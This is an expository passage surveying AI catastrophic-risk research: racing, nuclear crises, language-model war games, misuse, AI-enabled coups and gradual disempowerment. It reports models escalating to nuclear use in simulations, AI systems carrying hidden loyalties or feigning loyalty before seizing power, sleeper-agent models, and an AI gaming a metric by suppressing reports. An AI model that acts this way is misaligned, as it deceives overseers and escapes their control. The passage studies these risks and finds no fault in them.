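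Gan's results also complicate the finding about knowledge, because if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In the 2013 model, by contrast, teams can see a rival's lead but cannot copy what produced it. Gan also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace. Secrecy may therefore reduce the danger when there is no agreement, but make an agreement harder to maintain.

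*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a very large danger would not stop the race by itself. In its model, a disaster hits every competitor, and its size cancels out when a firm compares moving first with waiting. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that high risk rules out perpetual racing. The results probably differ because of different assumptions about whether a firm can lower the danger by holding back, or whether a rival would cause the same disaster a little later.

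There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely and advance one and a half. The unsafe choice also gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's risk of a setback after winning, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

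The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. An exploratory analysis suggested that players were mostly reacting to each other. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment didn't test how people treat a danger they share with everyone.

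### From an AI race to a nuclear crisis

A race between states can also lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three ways this could happen. Faster military systems leave less time to decide in a crisis. Governments may disagree about who is stronger, since AI is much harder to count than missiles, and both may expect to win. Or one government may fear that its rival is about to pull far ahead. It is uncertain how far such a race has begun. A US congressional commission called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AI as capable as people, but Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

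A large nuclear war would easily exceed the threshold of several million deaths. The main deterrent is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, according to a discussion published by 80,000 Hours. Submarines and mobile launchers provide it because they are hard to find. To prevent retaliation, according to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker would have to simultaneously stop the victim from launching as soon as its sensors detect the attack, destroy every missile submarine within minutes, and destroy the mobile launchers that China and Russia can disperse. Such a strike is nearly impossible today because attackers don't know where all these weapons are and lack missiles fast and precise enough to destroy them, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's version of the article.

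AI might find missile submarines by combining data from many sensors, but this is conjecture. Even very good tracking might not let an attacker destroy them all. If a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survives is 40%, and a single submarine can carry hundreds of warheads. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if a superintelligence planned them. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to fire.

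AI can cause the second step, shorter time to decide, without being used in nuclear forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that AI in conventional forces may speed up a crisis, and that opaque recommendations from a decision-support system can bias a leader towards acting. A government whose rival can find and strike targets faster has less time to check what it sees, so the mechanism is plausible, but it has not yet been tested in a nuclear crisis.

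There is historical evidence for the third step, a misread signal. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five incoming American missiles at its highest level of confidence. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, did not report an attack. Nazir and Imtiaz describe the incident in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* and think a report would almost certainly have led to a retaliatory strike. That is hard to know, because Petrov's superiors would also have had to believe the alarm.

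The last step is pre-emption, which means striking first because an enemy attack seems imminent. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In quiet times, the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in a million, and about 99% of alarms would be false. In a crisis, officials might put the chance at one in 10,000, and about half of alarms would be false. Suppose also that leaders rate the loss from being struck first at 100, the loss from striking first at 80 (the enemy would still retaliate) and peace at zero. If they only want to minimise their expected loss, they will strike when they think an attack is more than 80% likely, so they would wait after a crisis alarm. If AI made a first strike more effective and cut the loss from striking first to 40, the threshold would fall to 40% and the same alarm would lead them to strike. The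 enemy can make the same calculation, which gives it a reason to strike first.

These numbers are hypothetical, and the calculation omits the moral and political reasons real leaders have to hold back. No state has launched a nuclear attack because it feared that AI had exposed its forces, so this step is also conjecture.

AI could also make war less likely. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) notes that AI could improve how early-warning systems process and verify information. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* reports that many of the experts who worry about instability also see this benefit, and Rendall and colleagues add that AI might help monitor arms-control agreements. In the example above, a tenfold improvement would reduce false alarms to one day in 100,000. An alarm during a crisis would then be about 91% likely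 to be real, which is above even the original threshold for striking, so officials would have good reason to trust it. Better warning would therefore be safest if leaders also had more time or a second, independent way to check.

### Who decides to launch

People still control nuclear launches, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand the decision to a machine. It warns that arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines could make people more likely to choose war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have publicly supported human control in some form. But the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds no agreed rules on how AI may be used in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on enforcing human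 control.

A state might also want to give up some control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that automation could make nuclear threats more effective, because a threat to retaliate is more believable if the leader can't back out at the last moment. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues think such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

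Even if a leader gives the final order, AI could filter the sensor data, estimate the enemy's intentions and draft the options beforehand, leaving the leader a few minutes to approve one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* reports that AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems without adequate safeguards.

### Language models in simulated crises

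If leaders take advice from language models, the models' recommendations matter. In an influential early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for simulated nations. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the models chose from 27 preset actions during a crisis lasting 14 simulated days. All five escalated at first, and most chose violent or nuclear actions in rare cases, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones.

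Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in seven scenarios, such as a contest over resources or a fear of a first strike. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew.

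Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident intensified a nuclear move it had already made. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, but the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may have contributed to the difference.

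These rates come from about 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself. The set-up may also have encouraged escalation, because the instructions gave one of the two leaders a risk-tolerant style.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Across the models, the combined rate of threats and use was 31% when they were advising North Korea and 10% when they were advising the United States. Such differences could reflect bias or real differences between the countries'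 nuclear doctrines.

The two studies' rates of nuclear use look very different partly because a game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2% chance of nuclear use per turn would add up to about 28% over a game if the turns were independent. That is still far below 64%, and the rest of the difference may come from playing against an opponent who is also escalating, or from the game's design.

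Neither study shows that a government would act as the models did. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), a similar experiment, explicitly does not aim to show that models mirror human decision-makers or states. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts, in a simulated US–China crisis, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their multiple-choice format left out options such as private signalling or asking for more information. They recommend testing whether a model's advice changes people's decisions, which is the most important link in the military pathway.

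The benchmark does show that such advice is inconsistent, which is a reason to distrust it whatever its general tendency. All five answers to the same question matched in only 43% of the escalation prompts, and in 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader with time to ask only once would not know that the model might have given different advice on another run.

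## Deliberate harm by people: mass attacks and seizure of power

Some people would use AI to do harm on purpose, unlike a leader who may start an unwanted war by following a model's bad advice. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons as forms of misuse. This list combines the aim of destroying, as when a terrorist group releases a disease, with the aim of ruling. People who want to rule usually need a living population and a working economy. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* separates the two aims by sorting misuse by outcome. It has one class for wars, one for "totalitarianism" and one for "decay", which includes the spread of cheap weapons to terrorists.

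Mass attacks and seizure of power need separate treatment because reducing the risk of one can increase the risk of the other. If a company lets only five people use a dangerous system, hardly anyone can use it for an attack, but those five gain an advantage over everyone else.

### How AI could make mass attacks more likely

Bales worries that language models could help groups develop biological weapons that would otherwise be beyond them. A short calculation shows why the number of capable people matters so much. Let N be the number of people able to carry out a certain kind of attack, and let q be the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If q is the same for everyone and people decide independently,

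P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

where (1 − q)^N is the chance that all N people refrain. Suppose q is one in 100,000. With ten thousand able people, the chance of an attack is about 9.5% a year. With a hundred thousand it is 63%, and with a million an attack is nearly certain, with about ten expected each year. Nobody in this example has become more hostile. The danger grows because more people can act on hostility that was already there.

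Nobody has measured q, and both assumptions are unrealistic. People differ in how likely they are to attack, which matters mainly because the average probably changes as N grows. Suppose ten thousand people can attack today, mostly scientists whose colleagues know them well, and each has a q of one in a million. The yearly risk is about 1%. AI then enables another 990,000 people. If their q is one in 100,000, an attack in any given year becomes nearly certain. But the people most determined to kill may have already learned how. If the newcomers' q is therefore only one in 100 million, the yearly risk rises to about 2%.

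People also influence one another. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom expects that after one spectacular attack the idea would occur to people everywhere. If nobody attacks in nine years out of ten, but q rises to one in 10,000 in the tenth, the average is still one in 100,000. With a million able people, the chance of any attack in a given year drops from near certainty to about 10%, but the bad year brings about a hundred attacks. This pattern is less dangerous if a single attack would be catastrophic, and more dangerous if a society could cope with ten attacks a year but not with a hundred.

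Many attempts would also fail. If only one in a hundred succeeded, a million people able to attack would pose the same 9.5% risk of a successful attack as ten thousand whose attempts always succeeded. AI can help both attackers and defenders, since skill at finding software flaws is useful for breaking in and for making repairs. Bales sets the defensive uses aside to explore how things could go wrong, so that paper does not show which side gains more.

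AI could increase the harm from each attack as well. An attacker who once needed a team of specialists could use AI systems instead, and could then hit more targets at once. Having fewer human accomplices would also leave fewer people who might go to the police.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is about what would happen if technology made mass destruction easy. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way to make one with a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery. Very few people would want to blow up a city, but among billions there would probably be hundreds who did, out of hatred, for ransom or because of a delusion.

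The paper compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black one destroys, by default, the civilisation that draws it. People can draw balls but cannot put them back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

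- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

To count as devastation, an outcome must be at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

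An attack can be harder to carry out and still meet this definition if it does more damage. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people could build one small, bulky nuclear bomb in a year. If the same five people could instead make a disease that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. The hypothesis also covers dangers that involve no malice, such as weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first, or small harms that add up when very many people cause them.

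Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. No civilisation seems to have destroyed itself with its own inventions, which Bostrom attributes to luck. A critic could argue that defence also helped, since people have often found ways to protect themselves from new dangers. History cannot settle the question, because the hypothesis is about inventions nobody has made yet.

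The paper's most disputed claim is that a general capacity to deal with such inventions would require constant surveillance of the whole world. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of the paper, replies that Bostrom's claim is narrower than critics suppose. The commenter reads him as saying that mass surveillance would be necessary if a single malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions, and adds that he also discusses its drawbacks. The paper also suggests milder measures against particular dangers, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy the machines that make it.

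Surveillance that protects against attackers can also help someone who wants to rule. Martin describes a scenario in which a government introduces surveillance it really needs against terrorists with dangerous AI, then gradually extends it to other purposes until it becomes a means of oppression.

### Evidence from biology and computer security

In early 2025, Bales judged that language models already matched experts on some measures of biological ability but probably did not yet add much to the risk that biological weapons would spread. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with extra safeguards that year because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

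This does not show that novices would succeed, because a person who gets good advice still has to obtain materials and do difficult practical work without being caught. But a reassuring test result would now also be weak evidence, since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability.

The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct because attackers already use AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI to assist their operations. Martin considers cyberattacks and biological weapons the most worrying near-term uses of AI, partly because much of the work can be done with software.

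Even a serious cyberattack is usually far from a catastrophe. Bales gives the example of the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, which cost £92 million. To kill millions, an attack, like a very large accident, would have to disable a vital service that was slow to repair and had no manual fallback. But an attacker can hit the power grid, the telephone network and the repair crews' own systems in the same week, which accidents rarely do, and can attack again during the repairs.

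### PHP2Shell, a case where defence held

In October 2026 a pair of flaws called PHP2Shell tested defenders. The flaws had been in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, for more than a decade. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts that researchers found worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they stayed unfixed. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to help develop working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. The team reported its findings to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language.

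The foundation released fixes on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to use the flaws came on 17 October and that mass activity began shortly after the release. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether this had been a real emergency or an overreaction by the security industry.

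Accounts differ on how much damage the exploit did. According to the headline of Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, it ravaged servers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes a much milder outcome, and Whittaker wrote on 30 October that website owners had largely escaped a wave of mass hacks. The security analyst Sanabria, who was following events closely, had seen attacks succeed against decoy servers in the second week but knew of no real breach. The milder accounts are more convincing because they distinguish attempts from break-ins.

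Sanabria attributed the outcome partly to luck. The flaws were very hard to exploit, and none of the publicly available exploits seemed to work. Two security companies apparently had working exploits but did not release them. In terms of the formula, AI had helped make an attack possible, but N was still small, and the people it counted wanted to protect websites. Sanabria expected others to match them eventually. On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported a related flaw that reopened the attack route, in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*.

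The case therefore supports some optimism about software, where defenders can find a flaw first and distribute a fix worldwide within hours. It is less encouraging about biology, where defenders have to develop a vaccine against a new disease, manufacture it and give it to billions of people while the disease spreads.

### Why rulers have needed other people

If a million people are able to carry out a mass attack, one willing person among them is enough, but a coup can fail because one important group refuses to take part. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, points out that even dictators depend on soldiers to use force for them, civil servants to carry out their decisions, and workers to keep the economy going.

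In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within three days. Refusal does not always work. In 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, but the next official in line carried out the order.

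The need for helpers still makes most plots difficult. Suppose a coup requires twenty officers, each with an independent 90% chance of going along. The chance that all twenty do is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the coup requires only five, the chance is 59%. Real officers watch one another, so their choices are not independent, and Forethought notes that coups often succeed by creating the impression that they cannot fail. AI could let one person carry out a plot without having to persuade anyone else.

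### Three ways AI could replace them

The first is a workforce of AI systems that openly obey an institution's leader. During a crisis, for example, an army might rush to buy robot soldiers and have them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots would then carry out some illegal orders. A coup could follow even if nobody was planning one when the army bought the robots. It could also happen if the army kept many human soldiers, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

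Forethought does not expect AI systems to obey blindly by default, since the public and the courts will press for systems that follow the law. But the right behaviour is hard to specify. To prevent a coup, a robot soldier would sometimes have to refuse an order that its commander insisted was legal. People may not want to trust a machine with that decision, and with good reason, because a system that may disobey its commander is also harder to control.

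The second way is a hidden loyalty, in which a system appears to serve the law or its owner but secretly works for someone else. The head of an AI company might order obedient AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of systems. That generation would build it into its successors, and eventually into military systems that had passed every inspection. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. These experiments show that a model can conceal an aim, but not that a loyalty could survive several generations of models and a determined search by an army.

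Searching only the finished robots might be too late, though, because the army would be relying on the AI systems that designed them, and perhaps on AI inspectors from the same company. Forethought therefore recommends that outside auditors see the training data and code as well as the model, and that different human teams control different stages of development so that no one person can secretly add a loyalty.

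The third way is exclusive access to strong capabilities, which would be dangerous even if no army or ministry used AI. A small group with far better AI than anyone else could design weapons in secret, hack into military systems, or find legal loopholes to remove limits on its power. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and even a short lead might matter a lot. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. This is one researcher's estimate of something that has never happened. If it did happen, a four-month lead would be like having ChatGPT when everyone else had GPT-2, a model that could barely stay on topic.

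The three could reinforce one another, since someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plant loyalties that nobody else could find. The report, published in April 2025, stressed that all three would require much more capable AI than existed then.

### Who has taken over?

After such a coup, a few people would dominate everyone else. This would not be an AI takeover, because the AI systems would be doing what the people controlling them wanted. But the phrase "AI takeover" can easily suggest either a takeover by AI or one with its help. It also leaves open how much the new rulers control. The coups that Forethought describes begin in a single state, and would reach the rest of the world only if that state's lead in AI let it dominate the others.

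One way to tell a human seizure of power from an AI takeover is to ask whether the AI systems would give power back if the new ruler ordered them to. If they would, the ruler holds power. Otherwise the AI systems hold it, whoever appears to be in charge. But nobody may know whether the systems would obey until someone gives the order. Forethought describes a plotter whose AI systems only pretend to be loyal, so the coup succeeds until the systems seize power for themselves.

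A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks this is a serious danger in any such coup, because plotters have to trust AI to seize power and cannot easily use other people to control it. The reader adds that if AI took over a country and then handed it to the plotter, that would suggest developers had learned to make AI do what its users want.

Because of this ambiguity, two forecasters could agree on the probability of every scenario and still give different figures for "takeover" if only one of them counts coups by people.

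A coup in one country is not necessarily a civilisation-scale catastrophe, but it would become one if the new rulers killed millions of people, conquered much of the world, or used AI to make their regime permanent.

### Rival AI systems and resistance from institutions

One objection is that other people will have powerful AI too. Bales assumes, without arguing for it, that no single actor will decisively dominate the world in the coming decades. Even at the height of US power after the Cold War, other states and companies were strong enough to act as checks on it. Such checks would more plausibly prevent world conquest than a coup at home. A foreign government with good AI might deter an invasion, but it could probably do little to restore constitutional government in another country.

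Rival companies within the country could help more. If several of them supplied the army, a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would not give the plotter control of the others' systems, and each company's AI could monitor the others'. Models from different companies share many ordinary errors, but there is no obvious reason why a loyalty that one company plants would appear in another's model, unless the plotter has hacked both.

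The number of serious rivals is uncertain. Forethought expects fewer, because training costs are rising, early success in automating research could put one company far ahead, and governments may merge projects. The report also gives evidence for more rivals. Only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, compared with more than twenty since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two thirds each year, so less wealthy developers can often match the leaders after a year or two. Forethought considers this evidence weaker overall, but it suggests that a monopoly is unlikely while progress continues at an ordinary pace. If the leader could make three years' progress in four months, a rival that needs a year to catch up would be little help.

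Institutions may also resist. Soldiers in established democracies are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be, which is a large part of why coups there are rare. Armies are cautious about buying new technology, and a president who replaced officials with personally loyal machines would have to do so in view of courts, journalists and voters. This resistance seems the best reason to doubt that such a coup would be easy. However, much of it depends on the government still needing people's work. Officials can resign in protest and workers can strike, but neither matters much once AI can do their jobs. Institutions would therefore have to set limits before automating the work, when the danger might still look remote.

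Martin rates lasting totalitarian rule over most of humanity as severe but not very plausible, partly because totalitarian states are rare, and thinks a modest increase in authoritarianism is more likely. These ratings are only weak evidence against the argument about coups, because Martin describes them as initial intuitions and they concern something much larger than a coup in one country.

Forethought recommends that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. It also wants several independent parties to have access to the strongest AI, which seems to conflict with keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. As a compromise, it proposes that developers usually give the public access to AI that offers strategic advice, while several government bodies jointly oversee AI that designs weapons. With the value of q used earlier, giving a thousand people access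 to a system that could carry out a mass attack would create a risk of about 1% a year, compared with near certainty for a million people. A coup that depended on the silence of a thousand people in rival institutions would also be very hard to keep secret.

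## Slow failures: loss of human influence and harms that add up

Two related kinds of slow failure are structural risks. In the first, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, companies and governments might replace people with AI one task at a time, for ordinary reasons such as cost or speed, until people have little influence over either. A government that no longer depends on people's work could stop serving them, even if nobody plots a coup. In the second, several moderate harms make one another worse until a society can no longer cope with them.

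### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy, the state and culture mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to do the work, so they have to keep them fed, educated and reasonably cooperative whether or not anyone votes for that. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to overlook because every society has had it. They argue that if AI removes it, institutions may drift away from what people want.

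People influence the economy through what they buy, and most of them get their money from work. Kulveit and colleagues report that pay made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, pay would shrink, and so would the consumer spending that now guides what companies produce. Competition pushes companies to replace workers with AI, since a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power but needs years to train an expert. Firms and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make people less competitive even before AI could replace them.

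States rely on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that get most of their revenue from sources such as oil, which political scientists call "rentier states", tend to depend less on their citizens and give them less say. Suppose taxes on pay provide 80% of a government's revenue. A strike by half the workforce would cost it 40% of its revenue for as long as the strike lasted. If taxes on AI companies came to provide 90% and taxes on pay 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%. Citizens could still vote, but the government would lose much less by ignoring them between elections, or by weakening the elections.

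Kulveit and colleagues define culture broadly to include beliefs, habits, values and art. Harmful ideas have often spread, but an idea that ruined all its followers would eventually have no one left to pass it on. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep spreading such an idea without human followers. An early and mostly harmless case is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing became training data, and models from other companies could later adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

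Kulveit and colleagues conclude that trouble in one of these institutions tends to spread to the others rather than being corrected by them, because money, law and public opinion can weaken people's influence as easily as they can protect it. If AI took most jobs, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but it would also make people dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. The companies, meanwhile, could spend part of their profits on lobbying and advertising against the tax, much as the tobacco industry spent decades influencing policy and public attitudes.

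They distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but have little influence over where society goes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The second result also assumes that these businesses spend their money on their own purposes rather than on what their human owners want.

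### Earlier versions of the argument

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described a similar decline with a different cause. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. It can find messages that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it cannot find ones that help him decide whether Alice would be good for the country, because no quick test shows whether a message helped. Christiano expects AI to widen this gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not, so that society gets more of what it can measure and less of what the measurements were meant to track.

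Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, and victims report 800 of them. An AI system told to halve the reports could prevent 500 burglaries, or it could make reporting so tedious that half of the 800 victims who report give up. At first, officials would notice the trick and choose a better measure. As AI systems became more complex, officials would need other AI systems to check them, and they would have to train the checkers on something measurable too. Meanwhile, people really would be getting richer, and well-informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether things were going well. Christiano thinks there might never be a point when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

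Another AI researcher, Andrew Critch, gives competition a larger role in his version, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Critch's main story runs as follows.

1. Companies buy AI software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Companies that automate little fall behind, so the rest follow.
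3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until together they can operate without any outside firm. Critch calls this network the production web.
4. These companies replace nearly all their workers, with generous payoffs, and sell the public plenty of cheap goods. Regulators cannot follow what they are doing, and it is hard to prove harm in court while consumers benefit.
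5. Even board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content.
6. People eventually agree that the companies' aims are dangerous, but by then they depend on them and cannot shut them down.
7. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch tells the story in three ways, all ending in extinction. AI replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand better reports. But some countries attract business with looser rules, and stricter countries either relax theirs or lose importance. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant that will probably arrive no matter who leads, even if one member wanders off for a while. On this view, persuading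 a single company to stop would achieve little, and governments would have to reduce the competitive pressure.

Critch's three stories show that he can imagine several routes to the same ending, but not that the real economy would reach it. The last two steps need the most support. The companies' owners need oxygen too, and critics doubt that companies whose AI systems obeyed their owners would ever get that far. Critch answers that the facilities would be too well defended, and too closely tied to people's basic needs, for anyone to stop them. He asserts this in the stories without explaining how the owners lost the power to give orders.

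It is also unclear how slow such a failure would be. In a comment on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, argued that a partial loss of control would not last. If people still had fairly reliable AI, they would use it to repair the damage, and if they could no longer repair it, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano conceded that the slow phase might be short, perhaps about a year before robots took over. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, think people could lose their influence without a sudden advance in AI or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power.

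### How harms combine

All these stories follow one trend, the replacement of people. Bales instead considers what could happen if AI caused several different problems at once, and borrows the word "polycrisis" for crises that make one another worse. Bales assumes a world fairly like today's, in which many people and institutions share power, change is slow enough for people to respond, and AI agents don't pursue their goals without limit. The aim is to show that a catastrophe could begin without a dominant state, an overnight leap in technology or a power-seeking AI.

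Bales then sets out three claims, arguing only that each is plausible enough to deserve attention, not that a polycrisis is likely. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and greater inequality. The second is that these harms will interact, making the total much worse than the sum of what each would have done alone. The third is that the total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

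Bales puts the claim about interaction in words, but a simple formula makes it more exact. Let h_i be the damage that harm i would do alone, and let k_ij be the strength of the interaction between harms i and j. The total damage H is then

H = Σ h_i + Σ k_ij h_i h_j

where the second sum counts each pair once. With k = 0.1, every unit of one harm makes the other harm in the pair 10% worse. Three harms of 10 units each would add up to 30 if they were independent. Each of the three pairs adds another 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 10 units, so the total is 60.

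The interactions soon outweigh the harms themselves, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of harms. Six harms of 10 units form 15 pairs, so the total is 60 units from the harms plus 150 from the interactions, or 210. Preventing part of one harm also reduces its interactions with the others. If a government halves one of the original three harms from 10 to 5, it removes 5 units directly and 10 through the interactions, which lowers the total from 60 to 45.

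Nobody has measured the coefficients, and some may be negative. Bales gives the example of a dramatic AI accident that leads to careful regulation, which reduces other harms. If one of the three pairs had a k of −0.1, the total would be 40, and if all three did, it would be zero. The formula also leaves out feedback over time and effects that occur only when three harms are present together. It clarifies the claim that harms interact, but supporting that claim requires evidence about actual pairs of harms.

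Bales argues that many coefficients are positive by pointing to harms that damage a society's general ability to solve problems. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can use up the people and money needed for other problems, as Covid did in Britain, where the health system had little spare capacity at the worst moments. Wealthy people can shield themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so the people with the most power to act may be the least motivated to do so. Disinformation can leave people unable to agree on what the problem is.

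Even a very large H would be an existential catastrophe only if the harm were permanent. Bales suggests that the weakened society might let a few people gain extreme power and keep it, or hand most decisions to competing AI systems that nobody could control. It might also be less able to stop an AI takeover. Bales calls all these outcomes speculative.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis has a different ending. Smaller disruptions from AI build up and weaken society over a long period, until a trigger, which could be quite modest, causes a sudden collapse from which society cannot recover. Climate change is similar in that no single emission matters much but the total does. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which an existential catastrophe from AI would be an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence.

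Kasirzadeh's main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new ones have not appeared in large numbers. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Convincing fakes make public debate almost impossible, and constant surveillance discourages people from speaking freely. Each problem started small, and people saw the early break-ins to household devices as isolated incidents.

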